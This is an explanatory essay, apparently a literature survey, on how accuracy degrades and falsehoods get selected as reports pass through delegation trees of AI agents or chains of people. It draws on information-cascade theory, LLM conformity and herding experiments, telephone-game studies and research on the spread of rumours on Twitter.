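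If persuasiveness and accuracy both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ among the competing messages, the most persuasive of N messages has an expected accuracy about ρ√(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. Picking the most persuasive message therefore lowers expected accuracy only if ρ is negative. With 729 messages, the winner is expected to be about one standard deviation more accurate than average if ρ = 0.3, about one standard deviation less accurate if ρ = −0.3, and average if ρ = 0.

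The correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy could be negative in the upper layers even if careful reports are more persuasive overall. Suppose the first reader can look at the trial, and forwards any report that has either strong evidence or vivid writing. Readers further up see only the writing. Among the reports that reach them, the dull ones must have had strong evidence, while many of the vivid ones did not. Vividness and accuracy are then negatively correlated, even if they were unrelated among all the reports the first reader received. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

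### What a relayed message can carry

Most published theory about delegation deals with lost information, not selection. It starts from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which says that processing a message can't add information about its subject. Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this to teams of models in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The messages a team derives from a text can't contain more information about the right answer than the text does, so a single model that makes perfect use of the whole text will do at least as well as a team working from the messages. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that voting and debate can't be more informative than all the agents' private information pooled.

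These theorems compare a tree with an ideal reader who has taken in everything, but the official delegated because no such reader was available. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compare the loss at each handoff with the mistakes a model makes as its working text gets longer. They measured both on a bookkeeping task and predicted that splitting the work into five-step pieces would give better results beyond about ten steps. The split system did better at all three lengths they tested, 20, 50 and 100 steps, though they didn't test the crossover itself. *PACE* (2026) adds that teams can also escape the limit when a task needs separate contexts or parallel tools.

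Bottom nodes also bring in evidence that the nodes above them haven't seen. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) shows that information about the evidence can't increase over closed rounds of discussion, but can increase when a round draws on the evidence again. An extra layer may therefore give the official new information if it reads more trials, but if it only rewrites reports, it can at best present the same information more usefully.

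*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports how accuracy changed when copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked in a relay on 200 multiple-choice questions. The model got 90.7% right alone, 41.2% in a relay of two copies, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is worse than guessing among the four options. But only the first copy saw the question, and it was told to analyse the question without answering it, so the design probably accounts for much of the drop. In a smaller test, three copies scored 75.2% when they passed along a probability for each option and 58.1% when they passed along prose. These scores aren't fully comparable, because the first copy was in effect allowed to answer in the probability version.

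Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found no such collapse when models only had to restate a brief containing twelve facts. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts over six handoffs in every message format tested, and most of its losses came at the first step. A much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%. When Zeng replaced a name in the small model's messages with a wrong one, the error survived three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the name, so no reader could have corrected it. So e seems to be close to zero when a strong model only copies, and c is close to zero when nothing in the message reveals the error.

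Reading the same reports more carefully can't fix this. Ao and colleagues split a planner's risk of failure into the part caused by using its reports poorly and the part that would remain even if it used them perfectly. Reviewing the reports can reduce only the first part, and the second falls only if someone returns to the source. Poor use is still a real problem, as *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models sometimes struggle even with complete messages. Ao and colleagues also prove that reports chosen to settle a decision immediately can leave far more work for later recovery than reports that tell the reader which record to open.

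*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic analysis, based on single agents making a series of calls to outside tools. The researchers score the distortion of each response from 0 to 1 and use martingales, a mathematical model of a fair game, to show that the total over T calls stays within about √T of its expected value. They say this rules out exponential failure. But scores capped at 1 can't add up to more than T, and their sum is not the probability that the final answer is wrong. The experiments are more informative, with distortion staying at 0.50 to 0.55 per call for up to 60 calls, although the agents could consult a source each time, unlike the upper nodes of a tree.

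Fan and colleagues' proof also assumes that βB is below 1, where β is the share of a response's influence that lasts from one step to the next and B is the number of later queries it directly affects. This resembles the growth condition b(1 − c) < 1, though B counts affected queries and b counts competing reports. With the β of 0.7 that they treat as typical, the assumption fails even at B = 2, where βB is 1.4. All their experiments used B = 1, so the results don't show that a branching system would be safe. They also use this β to recommend returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps, by which point less than 5% of a response's influence remains.

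### What the evidence has to supply

Whether a real tree would behave like the better or the worse rows of the table depends on five quantities:

- The error rate e when nodes condense and combine reports, since plain copying costs strong models so little.
- The preference w for forwarding false messages over true ones, and whether it stays above 1 as the competition gets tougher.
- The share c that a reader catches of the falsehoods that have already convinced the readers below.
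- The correlation of errors, and especially whether copies of one person or model fall for the same things.
- The correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy among the messages that actually compete, including the few most persuasive ones.

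## Information cascades: copying conclusions without the evidence

A group can settle on a false answer even if nobody finds it more convincing than the truth. Two economics papers from 1992 showed how this can happen when people face the same decision one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. Even though everyone is honest, reasons correctly and wants only to be right, before long they all copy one another, and sometimes the choice they copy is wrong.

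Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes a hundred diners choosing between two restaurants. They know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each has also had a tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner with the single tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The next diner infers what that tip was. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All hundred end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

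### The arithmetic of a wrong cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. To apply their simplest model to the migraine drug, suppose that doctors decide in turn whether to prescribe it, and that at the outset it is as likely to work as not. Each doctor has tried it on a few patients and has a 2/3 chance of getting results that correctly indicate whether it works. A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. Suppose the drug doesn't work.

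The first doctor goes by the patients' results, and so wrongly prescribes the drug with probability 1/3. The second doctor can infer what the first one's results were. If the two sets of results agree, the second doctor makes the same choice, and if they conflict, the coin decides. The probability that both doctors prescribe the drug is

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

and the probability that both refuse is

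2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third doctor starts from scratch.

Suppose the first two doctors both prescribed the drug, but the third doctor's patients did badly on it. The first prescription counts 2 to 1 in the drug's favour. The second counts only 5 to 4, because it may have come from a coin flip. Together they make 5 to 2. The third doctor's own results count 2 to 1 against the drug, which brings the odds down to 5 to 4, so prescribing is still the better bet. The fourth doctor realises that the third would have prescribed whatever their own results were, so learns nothing from that prescription and does the same. The odds from the prescriptions stay at 5 to 2 however many doctors follow.

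There are two wrong cascades for every five right ones, so a cascade is wrong with probability 2/7, or about 29%. A doctor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so an endless line does barely better than its first member. Three doctors who decided separately and took a majority vote would be right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the line, and a majority vote among 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

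The 2/7 chance of a wrong cascade assumes that doctors with balanced evidence flip a coin. If they go by their own patients instead, it drops to 1/5. But Bikhchandani and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that some cascade is almost certain to start if the line is long enough.

Unlike Wentworth's argument, the cascade argument doesn't require falsehoods to spread better than truths. A doctor copies a true conclusion as readily as a false one, and the true one is more likely to come first. But nearly all the doctors' evidence goes unused, including the evidence that would correct an early mistake. A falsehood can therefore win without any persuasion when people pass on conclusions without the evidence.

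### What breaks a cascade

Cascades break easily, because the odds that the shared choice is right stay at 5 to 2 even after a thousand doctors have copied it. A doctor whose own evidence is right more than 5/7 of the time should trust it over all the earlier choices. If later doctors know that this colleague has better evidence, they may switch too. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else simply follows, so Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least informed people to choose first, although they find it hard to see how that order would come about.

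Public evidence can also break a cascade, even if it is slightly weaker than each person's private evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private evidence is right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 81%. An average of one release of public evidence per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But a weak public report that comes before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the early choices then reveal less about what the choosers knew.

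The most direct remedy is to pass on the evidence along with the choice. A doctor might still prescribe the drug against their own results, but the next doctor would see those results, and a long enough run of bad results would lead later doctors to stop prescribing it. Giving people more options to choose from helps for a similar reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range, such as a range of doses, instead of yes or no.

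Both papers also suggest keeping the first few choosers from seeing one another's choices. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the line might all agree to this, because those few would lose some useful information but everyone after them would gain several independent opinions.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was. Correct guesses earned money. A single ball therefore pointed to the right urn two times in three, the same accuracy as the doctors' results. Cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which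 the early guesses made one possible, and some led participants to the wrong urn.

People imitate others less than the theory predicts, however. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 cascade experiments. A participant who wants to be right should abandon a private signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against the signal were worse than 2 to 1. Most participants did not follow others when that was the better choice.

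Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated this stubbornness. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the observed draws, although the participants knew the true figure. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and 30,683 decisions, about 95% of them from the same data. By this estimate, people who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, not 44%, and earned 87% of what they could have. The three researchers also found hardly any bias in a separate experiment with almost 20,000 observations. In a review of this literature, *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) mentions another finding, that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others chose.

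A group benefits when some people stick to their private signals. Someone who does this may lose money on that round, but everyone later in the line learns what the signal was. In Banerjee's restaurant example, if the second diner had followed their own signal and chosen B, the other 98 would have chosen B too.

### Language models that see one another's answers

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found that language models have less of this stubbornness when the evidence is weak. The study gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The researchers estimated how much weight each source had in the model's answer. A weight of 1 is correct under probability theory. In a legal case, where every clue and adviser was right only 55% of the time, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and the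 advisers about 1.55. In a medical case with 67% reliability, all the weights were below 1, with the advisers' slightly higher. In an investment case with 70% reliability, the models gave more weight to their own clue than to the advisers.

Each level of reliability appeared in only one scenario, so something about the legal story might explain the difference. The researchers also scripted the advisers, so no cascade could develop. But the pattern is plausible. In a similar result, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) found in *Herd Behavior* that models switched to a single peer's answer more often when they were less sure of their own or when the peer seemed more confident.

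The experiment in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) more closely resembles a node reading its helpers' replies. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw answers from six simulated peers and answered again. The peers stated their answers without reasons, in lines such as "I go with (B)." The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers produced a smaller change, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%.

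The title somewhat overstates the asymmetry. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the split already favoured the right answer and left less room for unanimous correct peers to make a difference. The questions a model had got wrong were also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. The differences between models are more striking, with Gemma-2-9B giving up only 18% of its correct answers to unanimous wrong peers and Qwen2.5-7B giving up 96%. But Qwen also fixed 98% of its wrong answers when the peers were right, so it was copying them almost regardless of its earlier answer. Such a node would do very well when its helpers were right, but it would rarely catch a mistake they all shared.

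*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) let models influence one another over a long sequence, which none of the previous experiments did. It used 13 models and 168,480 simulated agents, and followed the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations. Another sixteen groups, of 720 agents each, saw a running count of recommendations for each song, and eight of those groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

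Every model chose differently when it could see the counts. On the researchers' measure of this shift, the average across models was nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order and four times when they were ranked by popularity. Parallel groups of the same model ended up with different favourites. When the list was ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose alone did, and this held for all 13 models.

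Songs that people liked tended to recover from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was about zero when the list was ranked. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs, while the models read lyrics. There was also no correct answer, so a cascade toward an unappealing song is at best a proxy for a cascade toward a falsehood. Letting agents sample twelve songs instead of four weakened the herding, which suggests that some of it arose because agents chose popular songs to read and left others unread.

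More capable models herded less in this experiment, so newer models may do better than these 13. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the reverse for teams of agents that assess applications. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The results may conflict because Hashemi and colleagues' agents saw only numbers. The position paper argues that larger models write more authoritative justifications, which makes it harder for the next agent to disagree. But larger models might also agree because they would have reached the same verdict independently, and a high rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations.

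### How a tree differs from a line

In the 1992 models, each person sees the choices of everyone who chose earlier. In the migraine tree, the three helpers who read the trials work separately, and only the helper above them sees all three answers. Claude Code's subagents likewise start without the conversation that led to their task. Both 1992 papers recommend roughly this separation for early choosers, so a tree has some built-in protection against cascades.

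To measure this protection, suppose that nine helpers all answer the same yes-or-no question, each with independent evidence that is right two times in three. In a line, the ninth answer is right about 71% of the time. In a tree, the helpers report in groups of three to three others, who each send the official their group's majority answer, and the official takes the majority of those. That answer is right 83% of the time. An official who saw all nine answers would be right 86% of the time, so the tree loses a little accuracy by sending up bare conclusions, but far less than the line loses.

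Unlike the doctors, the nodes higher up usually have no trial results of their own to ignore, only general knowledge and what the nodes below send them. The danger for them is misjudging how many of the opinions they receive are independent, which is the problem of correlated errors in voting.

A line can easily form inside a tree. A node might consult its helpers one at a time and show each of them the earlier replies, or it might put its own hunch in the task description, as in "Confirm that the drug works." Helpers who share a notes file can see one another's conclusions. The copying may also have happened before anyone built the tree, if two of the three documents at the bottom repeat a verdict taken from the third. The official then receives three reports that the drug works and cannot tell from the conclusions alone that only one rests on a trial.

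## Telephone-game experiments with people

The doctors and diners in the cascade models copy one another's choices exactly, but people who pass on a report in their own words change it. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described such changes in 1932, using a method like the game of telephone. In this method, now called a transmission chain, each participant receives only the previous participant's version of a message. Bartlett's best-known message was a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party of ghosts. British participants who retold it from memory made it shorter and more familiar. Canoes became boats, and the ghosts tended to drop out.

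Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used similar chains to study rumours, in work published in 1947. One participant described a picture to another who couldn't see it, and each listener then repeated the description to the next person. In the most famous picture, a white man holding a razor argues with a Black man on a train. In more than half of the chains that used it, someone eventually said that the Black man was holding the razor. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, notes that later researchers got similar results with students in Pakistan.

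Both classic studies suggest that retelling pulls a message toward what people already expect. But the participants also had to shorten the message and rely on memory, and a single person giving a short account from memory might have made many of the same changes. Similarly, if a forty-page trial report passes through a delegation tree and reaches the official as one misleading sentence, the cause may be the number of layers or just the difficulty of fitting forty pages into one sentence.

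### Relaying versus shortening

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, measured the two effects separately. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. Each abstract was about 2,000 characters long. A paid online worker cut it to about 1,000 characters, with instructions to keep the most important information, as if telling another person about it. The next worker saw only that version and cut it to 500. Later workers cut it to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or about ten words. Each abstract went through eight such chains.

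Other workers, the controls, cut the original abstract directly to each of the five lengths, again eight times per length. A 64-character control summary is as short as one from the end of a chain, but it has passed through only one person. Any systematic difference between the two groups should therefore come from relaying. If the researchers had kept the length constant and asked people to rephrase the text, workers could have just copied it.

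To score the summaries, the researchers listed the main facts in each abstract about the study's participants, treatment, outcomes and conclusion. Three workers judged whether each summary conveyed each fact fully, conveyed only its essence, omitted it or contradicted it. The workers disagreed in a third of cases, and the researchers reviewed every judgment by hand.

Relaying did the most damage to the most important facts. At the same length, workers in the chains conveyed the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the controls did. (That figure is from the paper's introduction. The results section states only that the gap exceeds 15 points.) Contradictions of the conclusion also became relatively more common in the chains as the texts got shorter. Of the facts that survived intact at 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the controls,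 while facts about the participants made up 29% and 14%, respectively.

One of the abstracts shows how this can happen. It reported a study of about 400,000 people in which coffee drinkers were more likely to die than others, but less likely once the researchers adjusted for smoking and other differences. In one chain, the second worker mistyped the number of women as 173,131 instead of 173,141, which did no harm. The third worker mentioned only the risk of death, although the study had also looked at particular causes. By the last summary, the chain contradicted the study's conclusion. A summary reverses the finding if it includes only the result from before the adjustment.

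A worker who has only 125 characters about coffee and 400,000 people, without the full abstract to show what conclusion the numbers support, may reasonably take the size of the study for the main point. This may be why Horta Ribeiro and colleagues saw what they call "tunnel vision", in which minor details became prominent. Even when a summary still contained the conclusion, the next worker was less likely to keep it than a worker who had the original abstract.

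Across the 128 chains, the loss fell mainly on conclusions. Because it has a direction, it reflects transmission bias as well as noise. The bias doesn't obviously favor persuasiveness, since a summary that describes the participants but omits the finding is less useful and hardly more convincing.

The comparison with the controls also helps designers of delegation trees decide whether one helper should reduce forty pages to a sentence or several should do it in stages. The results favour the single helper when the source is as short as an abstract. They don't show which is better when the source is too long for one helper to read properly, which is the reason for having a tree.

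### When an intermediate summary helps

An extra layer can also make a text easier to understand. At each step, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked the one of the eight summaries that fully preserved the most facts and examined the summary that the next worker wrote from it. These workers conveyed most kinds of fact at least as well as the controls, who did better only on the medical study's conclusion and the general description of the treatment. So a very good summary can be a better source than the original, perhaps because a medical abstract is full of jargon and the summary's writer knew about as little medicine as its reader.

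The researchers could identify the best summary by checking each one against a list of the facts. A node higher up the migraine tree has no such list, so it would have to judge the summaries by reading them, and it might prefer a fluent one that had lost the conclusion to a clumsy one that had kept it. When the researchers instead followed the worst summary at each step, one careless worker was enough to spoil the later versions.

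Keeping the original wording also seemed to help preserve facts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paired summaries of the same abstract that contained about the same number of facts but differed in how many of its key phrases they kept. Which summary a worker received made little difference at the first cuts, but at the later cuts, summaries with more original phrases lost fewer facts. The number of phrases kept is only a rough measure of how closely a worker stuck to the text, but the result suggests that a helper should quote the important words of a trial report instead of paraphrasing them.

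However, key phrases can survive retelling after their meaning is lost. As the chains went on, a key phrase that had survived so far became more likely to survive the next cut, while a fact that had survived became less likely to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that some phrases have an inherent "fitness" for survival. The right technical terms in a summary therefore don't guarantee that it reports the study accurately.

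The workers also took a quiz on the subject of each abstract. Among the controls, high scorers lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers. In the chains, quiz scores made no significant difference to how many facts workers lost, probably because earlier workers had already lost or garbled what an expert would have recognised as important. If this holds for delegation trees, expertise helps most at the bottom, where someone still has the source.

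### Facts scatter while the tone drifts

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people retell information in conversation, using the topic of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is controversial. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of the chemical, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on. The analysis covers 15 chains of up to ten people.

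The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the conversations. In a chain they present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end, so two of the five final pieces had not come from the first speaker.

Each chain lost different information. At the start, on average, 47% of the information in one chain's message also appeared in another's. By the tenth position, the overlap was 13%. One group ended up talking about Greenpeace protests and another about breastfeeding. Side effects, personal anecdotes and facts about where triclosan is found all had similar chances of disappearing. These losses looked like random noise, which in theory can be corrected by comparing many independent copies. But that would have recovered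 little by the tenth person because the copies had so little in common.

The tone changed more systematically. Moussaïd and colleagues counted sentences that presented triclosan as dangerous (negative) or safe (positive). Both kinds became rarer along the chain, but the positive ones disappeared faster. In the curves fitted to these counts, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first and 11% as many positive ones, so the ratio of negative to positive statements more than doubled. Most of the increase came early, with the ratio rising by about 27% at the first handoff and less than 4% at the ninth, although the type of curve the researchers chose builds in some of this slowing. If a preference for false messages faded at the same rate, a model that assumes a constant preference w would exaggerate the danger of deep trees.

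Negative statements aren't necessarily false. The experiment had no correct answer about how dangerous triclosan is, and an overly reassuring message would have been just as misleading. But the experiment does show that people with no stake in a question can push a message in one direction without anyone asking them to.

People's own opinions explain part of this. Those who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements and keep more of the alarming ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions also moved toward the tone of what they heard, with a stronger correlation of 0.55. This creates a loop in which each message shifts the listener's opinion, and that opinion shapes the next message.

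Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this loop over longer chains. After 50 retellings, the message was usually either strongly positive or strongly negative. In a chain of people who all began with the same strong view, a neutral message soon came to match that view and stopped influencing anyone. Even a neutral message among neutral people could become extreme, because a few chance changes in one direction swayed the next listeners, who then pushed it further the same way. In the simulation, extreme messages behaved much like Steiner's attractors, and the faster drift among like-minded people is a concern for a tree of identical copies. But the simulation assumes that everyone nudges the message toward their own view, and the weak correlation in the experiment suggests that this habit is far from universal.

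### Returning to the articles halfway down

If relaying is the problem, an obvious remedy is to show the original source to someone in the middle of the chain. Jagiello and Hills (2018) tried this in *Bad News Has Wings*, using written messages and 154 people. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven with food additives, which worry them less. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person.

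After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message, while in the other, the sixth person also received the original articles. Two more people then continued each branch.

Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as people passed them on, while those about food additives showed no significant trend. Overall, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Since the articles were evenly balanced, even the messages about food additives had a negative slant.

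The articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. People who had them distorted 20% of statements, while people who had only the message distorted 61%. Those with the articles also added many more statements that weren't in the previous message. But on nuclear energy their messages were still significantly more negative than those of the first people in the chains, who had read the same articles. Jagiello and Hills suspect that readers gave more weight to the message from a peer, and then used the articles to confirm it.

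They conclude that re-exposure was "ineffectual in reducing bias", which is stronger than their data allow. With only seven chains per topic, the lack of a significant difference between the two branches doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The finding that the balance did not fully return is firmer. In any tree where a reader sees a helper's summary before checking the trial, the check may therefore correct the details but leave the slant in place. Reading the trial first might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

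### Opinions in place of facts

The largest set of experiments concerns news. *The Dynamics of Distortion* (2021), by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim, draws on ten experiments with 11,000 participants, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*. As people summarized one another's summaries of a story, the summaries contained fewer facts and more opinions, and their tone became more negative, even when the original story was positive. The researchers call this "disagreeable personalization".

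Their explanation resembles Wentworth's picture of well-meaning helpers. In *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, an interview with Grigorian and Ngoh (2022), the three researchers said that people who add opinions and stress the negative are often trying to help. They want the audience to notice what matters, and bad news gets attention. The effect is strongest when retellers believe they know much more than their audience, which is the normal position of a helper in a delegation tree. The helper who read the migraine trial does know more about it than the helper above, who knows more about the drug's effectiveness than the official.

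This seems to conflict with Jagiello and Hills's finding that participants who rated their own knowledge of the topic higher passed on a smaller share of negative statements. But the two teams measured different things. Knowing a subject well may make people less easily alarmed, while feeling better informed than their listener may encourage them to lecture. If so, a designer might get more measured reports by using knowledgeable helpers and telling them that the reader is knowledgeable too. Melumad and colleagues similarly advise podcasters to imagine a better-informed audience.

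The drift can also be toward the positive. The researchers told Grigorian and Ngoh that retelling "invariably" makes news more negative, but in the same interview they described experiments in which people emphasised the good details about a product when those were more surprising than the bad ones. Retellers may therefore favour surprising details, and in most news the surprising part is bad. For a new migraine drug, the surprising part could easily be the three patients who stopped having migraines. Giving people access to the original story weakened the drift but didn't prevent it, whereas Jagiello and Hills found that access had no significant effect on the slant.

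In a telephone-style experiment that a researcher described for LSE (2019), people who summarized political articles for others made them shorter, less precise and more favourable to their own side. Those who learned the news from another person usually learned less than those who read it themselves, except when their informant belonged to the same party and knew more than they did. A good intermediary can evidently make up for the losses, as the best summaries of the medical abstracts did for most facts.

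### What people keep and what they choose

These experiments reveal little about selection, because each participant received only one message and had to pass something on. Limited space did affect which facts stayed in a message, especially in the shortened medical abstracts, but no participant could choose between reports from different helpers.

Stubbersfield makes the same criticism of most research on which content survives. The review divides transmission into choosing what to take in, remembering it and choosing what to pass on. Memory experiments test only remembering, but content that does well at one step can do badly at another.

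Emotionally arousing material has the most consistent advantage across the three steps. People notice threats quickly and remember them well. They also tend to believe claims about dangers more readily than claims about benefits, and to judge people who mention a threat as more competent. These tendencies would help the message that the manufacturer is hiding deaths. People also remember and retell information about social relationships better than other information, so a report about a quarrel among the researchers might outlast one about the drug's dosage.

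Evidence about how people choose what to pass on is more mixed. In one experiment without a memory task, participants chose to share threats with the next person more often than positive, neutral or other negative items. In other experiments, people preferred to share positive stories with strangers and negative ones with friends, and one team found no preference for negative content when the listener was present. People seem to care how a message makes them look. Stubbersfield therefore suggests that the preferences for threats and bad news work mainly through attention and memory. Helpers in a delegation tree usually have the text in front of them, so these preferences may be weaker there than in Bartlett's chains.

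Individuals often remember surprising exceptions slightly better than details that fit a stereotype, yet long chains of retelling tend to end with the stereotype. In one experiment, people drifted toward the stereotype only when they told a story to someone else, not when they merely recalled it. Apparently, people use familiar patterns because they want the listener to understand. Every report in a delegation tree has a reader, so an unusual trial result might gradually turn into the expected one.

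Two experiments with networks of people come closer to testing selection, because players could pass on either of two opposing messages. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal, and an informant knew whether a simulated disaster was about to strike. Safe signals spread significantly faster than danger signals, and their truth made no meaningful difference, so when a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread faster than the true warning.

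The players preferred reassuring messages, which favoured the truth when there was no disaster and the falsehood when there was one. In the earlier formula, w was above 1 in one situation and below 1 in the other, although the players' preference stayed the same. This corrects the idea that falsehoods have an inherent advantage, and is a counterexample to the general rule that bad news travels best.

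The preference changed with practice in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, where people played several rounds of a similar game. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but fewer in later rounds. The count for warnings included players who evacuated as well as those who passed the signal on, but this was true in every round, so it can't explain the reversal. Players had presumably learned that false reassurance could harm them. Nodes in a delegation tree have fewer chances to learn this, because they seldom find out whether the messages they forwarded were true.

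## Rumours: what people choose to pass on, and what corrections do

Social media provides a record of what people passed on when they were free to pass on something else or nothing, which most telephone-game experiments do not. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, where a cascade is a tweet that makes a claim, plus the chain of retweets that follows it. About 3 million people took part, tweeting more than 4.5 million times.

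The researchers established which claims were true by looking for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking websites, then tracing each reply back to the original tweet. The sites agreed on 95% to 98% of their verdicts. Fact-checkers might choose unusual stories, so three students also investigated 13,240 cascades that none of the sites had covered. The cascades on which the students agreed gave nearly identical results to the fact-checked ones.

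False claims spread further than true ones by every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade went more than ten retweets deep, but some false ones went past 19. The gap was widest for political claims. Popular accounts don't explain the overall difference, because the people who spread false claims had fewer followers and tweeted less. Bots don't explain it either, because they sped up true and false claims about equally. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted the original tweets.

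They suspected that novelty was part of the reason. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumours each user had retweeted with a sample of the tweets that user had seen in the 60 days before. The false rumours differed more from what people had already seen, and they drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. If it did, an honest helper could easily prefer novel messages too, and someone who is wrong about the facts can more easily say something surprising.

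### What remains when cascades are the same size

Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, so false stories might travel deeper only because they reach more people. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). When they compared true and false cascades of equal size from the same Twitter data, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that false stories that reached 100 people spread in much the same way as true stories that reached 100, but more false stories got that far. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false stories differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how readily one person passes the story to the next.

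A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in reach. If each share leads to 0.9 further shares on average, the average cascade ends after ten shares, and at 0.95 it ends after twenty. The large gaps on Twitter could therefore arise even if readers only slightly prefer falsehood.

The reanalysis removes the suggestion that falsehoods spread especially well through long chains, but it leaves intact their forwarding advantage, w, which is what selection depends on. If w were 1.7 in a delegation tree, and readers chose from a large pool, five handoffs would raise the share of false messages from 5% to about 43%. It is less clear whether the advantage stays constant along a chain. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) reports that the extra retweets for false rumours increased with depth, even after controlling for cascade size. This would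 make deep trees more vulnerable, but the measurement is unreliable because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who got a story from whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

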